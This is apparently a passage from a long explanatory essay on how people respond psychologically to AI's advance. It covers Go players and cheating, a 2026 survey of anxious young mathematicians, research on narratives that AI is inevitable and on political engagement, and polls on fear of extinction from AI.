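The Go teacher is more worried about amateurs. The teacher helped run an online school with an unrated practice league that offered no prizes. The teacher estimates that about half the students used AI to cheat in at least one game, and that one in ten did so regularly. Some were curious or lazy when they reached a hard move, and others didn't want to look incompetent in front of the school. In interviews, they insisted they were still in charge of their play and the AI was helping them express their own ideas.

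These students had a strong sense of agency even though the AI chose many of their moves. Like the winners of the rigged puzzle game, they overestimated their control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether someone is still doing the work. The essay is one teacher's account, and the teacher says they meant to convey an impression from anecdotes, so the estimates may not hold for other schools.

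Chess players have faced the same problem for longer. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, accused IBM's engineers of cheating after he lost to their computer Deep Blue in 1997. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* recounts that he later withdrew the accusation and in 2017 published a book arguing that people can learn from AI if they get over feeling threatened. According to the Go teacher, human chess went on to flourish online, while no more than a few hundred people at a time watch the yearly computer championship. The teacher's explanation is that spectators come for human drama rather than perfect moves. The audiences the teacher describes fit that explanation, but they are one observer's impressions and not a count of players. The teacher adds that chess websites detect cheating automatically and punish it, which Go servers seldom do, so online chess players can be more confident that their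 opponent is human.

### Young mathematicians in 2026

Go players had one event to absorb in 2016, while mathematicians had several in 2026. In February of that year Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, perhaps the top prize in mathematics, still called the subject "quite 'safe'" (quoted on the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI announced ten more advances in August. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it announced more than 700 further solutions.

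Three mathematicians at MIT asked graduate students and postdocs how they felt about AI in math (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*). They collected 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% of respondents were graduate students. The table uses figures from The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, which reports the results shown in the original survey's charts.

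| Topic | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | Fell: about 70% | Rose: 9% |
| Motivation to do research, as a result of AI | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Getting a tenure-track job, given AI | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | Very unhappy: 86 people | Very happy: 6 people |

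(Some news reports say that 76% had become less likely to stay, and the survey's conclusion gives 75.5%, but the chart shows about 70%.) Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that 69% also worried that research funding would move from universities to AI companies, and 59% worried whether mathematics would still be a rewarding career in ten years.

The written answers show what some people meant by losing motivation. One respondent said the worries were "genuinely affecting my mental health". Another found it hard to do research or go to seminars when no individual's work seemed likely to matter in future. A third spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, then watched AI immediately find a much shorter one, and decided to stop attempting technical proofs alone.

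Several respondents had changed what they worked on because they might lose the credit. One feared spending two months on a well-known conjecture only for AI to solve it in a single attempt, and this fear had put them off at least two projects. In terms of helplessness research, the reward had come to depend less on doing the work. But this respondent was still doing mathematics, and others were looking for problems where effort would still be rewarded, such as conceptual questions or ones they had invented themselves.

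Some were working harder. One felt sadder about research and under more pressure to produce results to stay in the field. Another was getting more done with AI but was much more pessimistic, because AI might soon be better at the remaining tasks too. Neither was passive like the yoked dogs. A few were content. One said pushing the frontier forward had never been the main point and they just wanted to know the answers, however they got them.

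Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as scientific data. They spread it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it, and those most upset about AI may have been the most likely to reply. They printed about half of the written answers, chosen at random, so they probably didn't pick the gloomiest, but readers can't tell from those answers how common any reaction is. They also didn't measure depression or follow anyone over time. Almost everyone answered before the October release of more than 700 solutions, so the mood may have worsened since.

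Another problem with the 70% figure is that the question behind it didn't mention AI. It asked whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the last couple of months. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, given the subject of the survey, but money and hiring could also have affected their answers. One respondent described the job market as already depressing before AI.

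### What senior mathematicians said

Established mathematicians disagreed about how AI would affect their profession. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the field's main congress in July 2026, many of whom were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to handle technical details while people came up with theories, and thought the joy of mathematics would survive. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the same time, was confident that AI would very soon be superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. He was as pessimistic about the profession as many of the students, which had recently led him to join OpenAI's safety team. He was also urging others to go into AI safety.

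Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, said that people early in their careers were generally more anxious because they were less established. This fits the experience of Matt Baker, who writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that AI is "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career", although he also fears that things worth protecting could be irreversibly destroyed. In a May 2026 guide for beginning mathematicians, the MIT professor Pavel Etingof advised them to use AI to learn more mathematics and to make sure they understood whatever they discussed with it.

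Seniority probably helps protect people from discouragement, but part of the difference between the interviews and the survey may be due to timing. The interviews took place in July, and the survey in September and October, after the Navier–Stokes announcement. A fair comparison would ask professors and students the same questions in the same week.

Some students resented the reassurance. One was tired of hearing tenured professors talk about the value of understanding when it did nothing for the next generation's anxiety. Another wanted guidance from institutions "instead of platitudes". VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have together pledged $15 million to a fund for mathematicians, but that students don't seem to think it has changed much.

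### Why Go protects its professionals better

Go tournaments are contests between people, so a human will win the next title and prize however strong AlphaGo's successors become. Choi and colleagues note in the 2025 study that leading professionals earn more than $100,000 a year in prize money. AI took away Lee's chance of being the best player, human or machine, but anyone who trained hard enough could still compete for the human championship. AI also doesn't use up the games available to people, because every game starts with an empty board.

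Mathematics is different because people pay for it partly to get results, and a theorem needs proving only once. A student halfway through a problem when AI solves it can still learn from finishing, but will probably not get a paper out of it. An employer may decide it can buy the results elsewhere. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral grant. Tournament organizers don't face that choice, because hardly anyone would watch a tournament without human players.

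This may explain why being young helped Go players but hurt mathematicians. Young Go players could learn a great deal from AI and still prove themselves by beating other people. Young mathematicians can learn from AI too, but they prove themselves by publishing, and one of them asked how hiring committees would recognize talent once AI could replicate a candidate's papers. Some also suspected that rivals with longer publication lists were hiding how much they used AI. That resembles the cheating in online Go, except that mathematicians haven't agreed on what counts as cheating.

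Many mathematicians at the July congress said that solving open problems was only one of their subject's aims, and that people could go on explaining and understanding proofs that AI had found. Brandenberger and colleagues asked respondents whether they would still want the career if this became the main creative task. In their written answers, several doubted that they would enjoy it or that anyone would fund it on a large scale. Spectators support human chess and Go, but it is less clear who would pay thousands of people to understand theorems.

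The two records also measure different things. The Go studies tracked how well people played over several years but not how they felt, while the mathematics survey covered only mood, over three weeks. Go professionals might have given equally bleak answers if surveyed in the summer of 2016.

### Despair and realistic pessimism about jobs

A student who expects fewer jobs in mathematics and plans accordingly may be right, so a large drop in the number of people planning to stay in a field is not enough to show that they are in despair. Young scientists also react strongly to bad career news that has nothing to do with AI. In March 2025, as the US government moved to tighten research funding, economists surveyed young biomedical researchers about their plans. A third of those who had expected to pursue an academic career no longer did, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers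 raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). The respondents had to recall what they would have answered six months earlier, which may have exaggerated the change.

Some of the mathematicians were pessimistic but not hopeless. One planned to carry on for now and be ready to change careers if necessary. Another was waiting to see whether the profession would find a way to coexist with AI, and would leave if it didn't. They expected their actions to make a difference to their own lives, even if they couldn't save the job they wanted.

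It also matters whether the pessimism is specific or global, in the terms of the 1978 theory. Someone who believes "there will be few jobs in pure mathematics" can still work hard at teaching or applied research, but someone who believes "nothing I do will matter" has no such alternative. Some of the written answers come close to the global version, including one from a respondent who wrote of a new age in which human efforts become unimportant. But a written survey answer is weak evidence of how someone spends their time.

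Realistic pessimism also has to match the evidence, and in autumn 2026 there was little evidence about jobs. One respondent found it equally plausible that AI would reduce the demand for mathematicians or increase it, because they would be needed to keep up with AI's output. A student has good reason to think the odds have worsened, but one who is certain that no jobs will be left is claiming more than anyone knows, and may give up a career that was still possible.

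Grief over the work itself is separate from both. Lee could have kept earning money from Go, and several of the students would be unhappy in a secure job if it no longer involved proving things. Better employment forecasts would not help them much. Neither would treatment aimed at a mistaken belief, because they may be right that the activity they loved is changing. Lee responded by doing other things with Go. Whether the students find something similar in mathematics will depend partly on which parts of the subject universities keep paying people to do.

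## Does hearing that AI is inevitable make people feel powerless?

The mathematicians who answered the 2026 survey had watched AI do the kind of work they had trained for, but most people know about AI's advance mainly from what others tell them, and they often hear that it will continue whatever anyone does. Researchers have found that some German school students and some adults who use chatbots every day feel powerless about AI. It is much less clear that talk of inevitability causes the feeling, because the closest experiments varied what people were told about jobs, not about whether anyone could change the outcome.

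In those experiments, gloomy forecasts tended to make people more concerned about jobs, and in the largest one they also made people more likely to want politicians to intervene. The effects on people's own willingness to act were mixed.

### Who calls AI inevitable

An inevitability narrative is a public account in which nobody can stop or steer the advance or adoption of AI. According to *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), people often use such narratives to argue that we need to adopt AI, or that we must adapt to and prepare for developments that are still speculative.

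*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea that AI is inevitable back to 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. Later writers such as Ray Kurzweil claimed that AI would inevitably surpass human intelligence. The paper also cites an analysis of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which described AI as inevitable and disruptive.

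They also compare three groups that disagree about nearly everything else: people who warn of human extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible, and critics of the harm AI does now. They argue that all three treat AI's course as already decided. That seems too strong for at least two of the texts they analyse, whose demands would make no sense if nobody could stop AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, calls for an international effort to halt AI or regulate it strictly. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants people to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

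Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on the oversight of AI, held in 2023 and 2024, and sorted passages into themes. One of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", an image Senator Cory Booker had used at an earlier hearing. The other two themes were that AI will bring tremendous benefits and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

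Some of Leach's other examples are less clear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a choice between giving society time to come to grips with AI and building a very powerful system in secret, then releasing it all at once. Leach points out that Altman left out the option of not building it, but concedes that he never called AI inevitable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this as a sign that belief in inevitability discouraged senators from limiting the technology. But Blumenthal then complained about a gold rush with no rules and too few law enforcers, so he seems more likely to have wanted rules and doubted that a pause was achievable.

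Leach also notices that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that the wrong regulation would hold it back. If regulation can hold AI back, someone has the power to slow it, and the argument is about whether they should.

The hearings show powerful people telling other powerful people that AI is inevitable, but not whether this changed any senator's mind, since Booker and Blumenthal may have held these views before anyone testified.

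### Students who think the future is already decided

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) describes how claims that AI is inevitable may affect teenagers. It draws on workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German school students aged 15 to 18, about social media, AI tools, data protection, predictive analytics and the stories people tell about AI. The students repeatedly said that they had little influence and felt hopeless about the future. Siebold and colleagues call this AI resignation and trace it to four "contradictory pulls" in the students' lives.

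The first pull is between enjoying social media and chatbots and depending on them. One student noticed that he no longer got bored because he always reached for TikTok, and asked what else he was supposed to do. The second comes from schoolwork, where ChatGPT makes answers easy to get but leaves students doubting that they are learning anything. "I think we're all just getting dumber," one said. In the third, students set limits on their screen time, override them, and blame their own lack of self-control rather than the design of the apps. The fourth concerns careers. An 11th grader had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, thinking that AI would probably be able to do the job soon.

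Only the fourth pull clearly depends on a belief about AI's future. The third is closest to learned helplessness, because the students have repeatedly tried to change something and failed. They also attribute the failure to something about themselves, which according to the 1978 theory should lower their self-esteem. But the third pull is about phones and apps in general, and teenagers could feel it even if nobody had told them that AI was inevitable.

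Siebold and colleagues also claim that resignation serves the AI industry. In their account, companies present AI as unstoppable. The article cites, for example, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, in which executives answer calls for regulation by saying that competitors would overtake them if they slowed down. People who already feel powerless find it easy to believe that AI is unstoppable. They keep using systems they distrust and stop imagining that the technology could be different. Their use then makes AI look as unstoppable as the companies said it was. Siebold and colleagues call this a "strategy of power", by which they mean a pattern that emerges from many separate decisions, not a conspiracy.

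This is plausible, but the workshops don't test it. If resignation protects the industry, we would expect resigned students to ask for less regulation than other students, but the article doesn't compare the two groups. An industry can also benefit from people's resignation without having done much to cause it.

Workshops like these can show that a feeling exists, how people describe it and what they connect it with. A questionnaire about AI anxiety would probably have missed the student who keeps deleting his own screen-time limits, or the would-be architect. But the article doesn't report how many students took part, so readers can't tell how common the feeling is. The workshops also had no comparison group that had heard less about inevitability. Some sessions were about data collection and narratives of AI, which may be part of the reason students talked about powerlessness.

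Siebold and colleagues see resignation as a reasonable response to a few companies holding most of the power, rather than as a private psychological state or a personal weakness. In that respect it differs from learned helplessness, in which people wrongly believe they have no control, because a student who thinks they have no say in how companies build AI can be right.

Frimpong and Hogan (2026) propose a more testable version of the idea in *AI Fatalism's Impact on Perceived Job Outcomes*. They define AI fatalism as the belief that AI-driven outcomes are predetermined and that individual effort makes no difference. They predict that this belief makes students more pessimistic about their job prospects by lowering motivation and self-efficacy and raising anxiety. They were still collecting data when they presented the plan at a 2026 conference, so they had no results to report.

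Their second planned study is an experiment in which students compare themselves with AI-generated work and do two tasks in sequence. That could fill the gap left by the puzzle-game research, which had no second task. However, seeing better work from an AI gives students reason to believe that AI is superior, not that its effects are predetermined. If the students then tried less hard, it would be difficult to tell which belief was responsible.

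### Feeling capable at home and powerless in politics

Adults who use AI every day describe a more mixed experience. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, the ethnographic study that included Charmaine, researchers from Google and the consultancy Gemic sorted the gains their 51 participants reported into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating large systems and institutions. The last kind was the rarest, and even those gains were personal. Koh, a father in Singapore, used AI to learn about autism so that he could judge whether his son's clinicians were competent, which gave him more control over his son's care but no more influence over health policy.

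Participants generally did not feel that using AI helped them shape the labour market, government or the technology itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. "It's just going to happen."

This is universal helplessness, not doubt about Elsa's own abilities. A person can lack influence without feeling hopeless. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore, had no more power over AI than Elsa did, but he expected his government to regulate it for the benefit of society.

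The interviews took place in 2025, before AI agents were widespread, and only in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Google paid for the study and has an interest in hearing that chatbots empower people. The study also lacks a baseline, which is a bigger problem for the question of inevitability. Few people feel able to change the labour market, with or without AI, so Elsa might have said the same about globalization or climate change.

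### What happens when researchers change the forecast

Unlike interviews, experiments can separate the effect of a message from everything else in a person's life. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The fourth group got no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

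All three forecasts presented the change as coming, so comparing people who received a forecast with people who received none is a better test of the effect of inevitability than comparing forecasts with different dates. Together, the forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences. Support for limits on automation did not fall, as it might have if the forecasts had convinced people that policy was futile. This is only indirect evidence, since people can support a law that they think has no chance of passing.

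UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. In 2024, many participants had good reason to doubt that AI would threaten most professions within two years, so the same experiment might produce different results now.

A second set of experiments did find political withdrawal. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) began with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. The belief was mild, averaging 3.16 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, and the data date from 2021, before ChatGPT (ScienceBlog, *Why Fears About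 Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*).

Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States to test whether the belief causes the withdrawal. Some participants read a scenario in which AI replaces jobs, and others one in which it creates them. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI.

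The experiments compared the two scenarios only with each other, so the gap might come from bad news discouraging people, good news encouraging them, or both. Raff says in AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* that the psychological mechanism needs further research. Feeling powerless would probably make people less willing to engage, but so would being angry with politicians and thinking the whole system had let them down.

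The largest experiment did have a neutral group, and its results make the answer less clear. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while the neutral group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, compared with reading nothing.

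| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: fewer jobs and worse working conditions | +6.7 percentage points | No significant change |
| Balanced: an uncertain future with good and bad effects | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic: new jobs and higher productivity | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

Bad news about jobs made people want more government action but did not significantly change their willingness to sign. Good news made them less willing to sign, which is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, where people who read the good news were more willing to engage.

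The findings may conflict because the messages differed. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic politician also promised policies to protect workers, so participants heard about both a threat and a response to it, a combination that the extended parallel process model links to action. Granulo and colleagues' scenarios were about whether AI would replace jobs or create them. The two teams also asked participants for different things. Someone willing to sign a petition, which is a small, specific act, might still not be interested in "engaging politically" with AI in general.

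Both teams mostly measured intentions. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Participants read one statement once, so the experiments can't rule out that years of headlines gradually make people feel resigned.

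People who expect AI to replace workers don't seem to think politics is useless, at least when asked about policy. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* divides respondents by how they think AI affects the economy. The largest group, 37.5%, expected a range of harms, including lower wages and fewer jobs. This group tended to favour taxing AI, regulating it and slowing its adoption. They may still doubt that their own participation would help, which would reconcile this finding with Granulo and colleagues' results.

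As a remedy, Granulo suggests that communicators could tell people that AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices" (LMU, *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, 2026). His team's experiments did not test that message. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement called the future uncertain, and people who read it were less willing to sign a petition. But calling the future uncertain is different from saying that voters can shape it. Someone who accepts that nobody knows what AI will do to jobs may conclude that it's too early to sign anything.

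### Giving in or pushing back

Older psychology research offers two rival predictions about how people respond to something that seems certain. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) found that people rationalize it. Before the 2000 US presidential election, the researchers gave participants different estimates of each candidate's chances. Participants who cared about the result found a candidate more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they supported his opponent. By this logic, people who come to see AI as inevitable should start to find things to like about it.

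Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, predicts the opposite. Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom when someone seems to be taking it away. Futures Garden's *Reactance and future narratives*, an essay on a personal website, applies the theory to predictions about AI and argues that the more loudly someone insists on a single future, the more people resist. An employee who hears that everyone will have to use AI might refuse a tool they would otherwise have tried.

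Neither theory predicts helplessness. People who have rationalized AI are passive but fairly content, while people experiencing reactance are annoyed and active. A third possibility is the resignation that Siebold and colleagues describe, in which people dislike what is coming but go along with it.

Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults whether they would support automating various occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and more cheaply. Support rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Friis and Riley varied how good the AI was, not how certain it was to arrive, so the increase may not show people rationalizing what they see as inevitable. Someone who opposes AI accountants because they make mistakes could reasonably support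 them once the mistakes stop.

The design also makes the size of the jump hard to interpret. The same people answered both times, and the second time they were told that AI was now better and cheaper, which may have suggested that their answers ought to change. Even then, a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits because people thought it was wrong to use AI there, however good it became.

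Opinion polls don't fit well with rationalization. If people came to like what they couldn't avoid, they should have warmed to AI as it spread. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. Only 9% of all adults thought it did more good than harm. However, Gallup's question wasn't about whether AI was inevitable, and young people may have turned against it because of bad experiences or news about jobs, not because they felt their freedom was being taken away.

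Some workers do resist. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, half of them senior executives, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Among Generation Z, 44% did. These figures are not strong evidence of reactance, because "sabotage" included using AI tools the employer had not approved as well as refusing to use AI. People who use unapproved AI tools can hardly be rebelling against AI. Writer, one of the two firms behind the survey, sells AI to companies.

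On balance, the evidence counts against rationalization as the usual response to AI so far. Young adults have grown more hostile to AI, and people who read the pessimistic statement about jobs wanted more intervention. That doesn't establish reactance, because people can reasonably want protection from a threat without feeling coerced. People might also resist while the outcome seems open and rationalize it once it seems settled. To test the effect of inevitability directly, researchers could give everyone the same forecast and tell only half of them that nothing can change it. They could then measure how much participants like AI and whether they take a real chance to influence how a school or employer uses it.

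### When the claim is true

Some claims of inevitability are true, or close to it. Dally supported the remark about the genie by noting that AI algorithms are widely published and that anyone can send the software around the world at the press of a button. Once a program is published, nobody can recall every copy. Critics of inevitability narratives sometimes write as if showing who benefits from a claim also proved it false.

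Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have also held up better than many sceptics expected, and McCarthy's 1961 prediction now looks more like foresight than marketing. In 2026, AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This makes it hard to maintain Leach's description of AI systems as copying patterns from existing work, or the view, which Leach quotes approvingly, that the technology will never live up to the hype.

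But AI could keep improving and people could still affect how it develops. Building the largest systems takes enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power, which Leach notes a few companies control. That should make it easier for governments to limit new systems than to recall old ones. The executives may be right that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, but this doesn't tell us what would happen if an agreement slowed them all. Such an agreement might be very hard to reach, but people can still have a sense of collective efficacy if they believe it is possible.

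Some of the people who make these forecasts can also affect whether they come true. When Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen, he was one of the hundred senators who could have voted for one. If enough legislators think a pause is impossible, none of them will propose it, and the prediction will come true partly because they believed it.

People have already changed some outcomes that others called inevitable. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* collects cases in which individuals and groups have challenged the way organizations build and use AI. Its sources include reports on the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting, and on small towns that fought data centres. None of this stopped AI from advancing, but the strikers could meet their goals without stopping it. Elsa is right that she can't stop AI by herself, and telling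 her otherwise would be false comfort. How much she could do with others depends on what she wants to change. A single union won rules for its own members, while a worldwide halt would need rival governments to agree.

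## How common is distress about AI, and who feels it?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It is much harder to say how many were distressed about it. Pollsters usually ask whether people think a catastrophe is possible or are concerned about it. They rarely ask how AI makes people feel, and almost never ask whether people feel able to do anything about it, which matters most for helplessness.

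Suppose a nurse thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If a pollster asks, she will probably say this concerns her. She is distressed only if the thought upsets her, for instance by keeping her awake. If she thinks nobody can change the odds, she feels unable to act, and that could be true even if she isn't distressed.

### Belief and concern

The 73% figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other pollsters have asked similar questions and got very different numbers. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that the research firm Public First ran for POLITICO. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports one for the magazine The Argument. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives figures from Yahoo News and YouGov. YouGov has also asked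 about technology in general.

| Poll | What it asked about | Answer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | 1,770 adults |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned | US adults |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | 3,008 registered voters |
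| POLITICO and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | 2,064 adults |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned | 1,202 adults |

(The dates and sample size for Quinnipiac come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, which gives a margin of error of 3.5 points.)

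Two of these polls asked whether AI was likely to wipe people out, and almost twice as many people said yes in one as in the other. Differences in the samples, answer options and earlier questions are a more likely explanation than belief halving between October 2025 and June 2026, since other surveys found people growing warier of AI in that period. Many people probably have no settled estimate of the chance of extinction and work out an answer when asked.

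Wording probably also explains part of the gap between YouGov's 41% and Quinnipiac's 73%. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which a person can feel while thinking it very unlikely. YouGov asked about a technology that *will* end the human race, and didn't single out AI. But Quinnipiac's poll came after weeks of public warnings, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, so some of the difference may be a real rise in concern.

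POLITICO reported that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That figure combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly do so, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. "Moderate" might mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes POLITICO's summary. The summary is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that 63% expect AI to destroy humanity.

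People who worry about human survival may fear what other people will do with AI more than what AI will do on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

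Jain's poll is the most useful for judging how much these beliefs trouble people. In it, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI as a top-two issue.

Jain's headline says these voters "don't care", but there could be other explanations for the numbers. Someone struggling with rent and medical bills could rank AI third and still care about it a great deal. Someone who feels powerless might leave AI off the list because they don't expect politicians to do anything useful. Still, if a quarter of voters were in acute distress about extinction, more people would probably have named AI. The result fits the suggestion in the 1978 theory of helplessness that people grieve over what is on their minds.

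### How AI makes people feel

Between 24 February and 4 March 2026, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI made them feel. According to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence*, about 42% said it made them anxious, roughly the same as a year earlier. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31% over the year, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%.

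The growing feeling among young people was anger, which doesn't look much like helplessness. The fall in hope is more worrying, but the 82% who didn't say AI made them hopeful were not all hopeless. Many may have felt little about AI or expected things to stay as they were.

Fear of extinction may have had little to do with these feelings. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suspects that the change comes from students who have paid for four years of college and now see AI disrupting the industry they trained for. He notes that heavy users also became angrier and less hopeful, so avoiding AI can't fully explain why people dislike it.

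The therapy company Thriveworks reports that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, but this is weak evidence. The company's article gives no sample size, dates or question wording, so readers can't tell whether people brought up AI themselves or chose it from a list, which would probably produce a much higher number. Thriveworks also benefits if people see worry about AI as a reason for therapy, which its article recommends. Even if the figure is right, a person can name AI as a source of anxiety without being distressed most of the time.

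The same article cites a study in *JAMA Network Open* of more than 20,000 US adults, in which people who used AI more reported more symptoms of depression and anxiety. It is not evidence about whether fear of AI makes people ill.

### Who is more worried

Concern about AI has risen fastest among young adults. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults, and 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. That share was up from 39% in 2024 and 31% in 2021, and only 11% were more excited than concerned, according to Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

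But young adults' concern about AI has risen to nearly the level of everyone else's. Among adults of all ages, 52% were more concerned than excited; *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the figure as about half. Worry about jobs seems to be a large part of the reason for the rise. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73%.

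The age gap in concern about extinction may be wider and may have appeared earlier. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Until recently, young adults were also the age group most optimistic about AI in Pew's surveys, so people can apparently fear extinction and still like the technology.

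Answers differ by political party on some questions but not others. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But in the POLITICO poll, 17% of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Personality may matter too. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023 about what they called p(doom) attitudes. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half the participants first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes, and then everyone filled in questionnaires about AI, personality, loneliness, self-esteem and social skills (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

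Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", though Hedrih doesn't give a percentage. According to the abstract of Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, people who were more neurotic or lonelier had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. People who were agreeable, at ease with technology or in good "social health" (a combination of self-esteem, sociability and social competence) had more favourable views.

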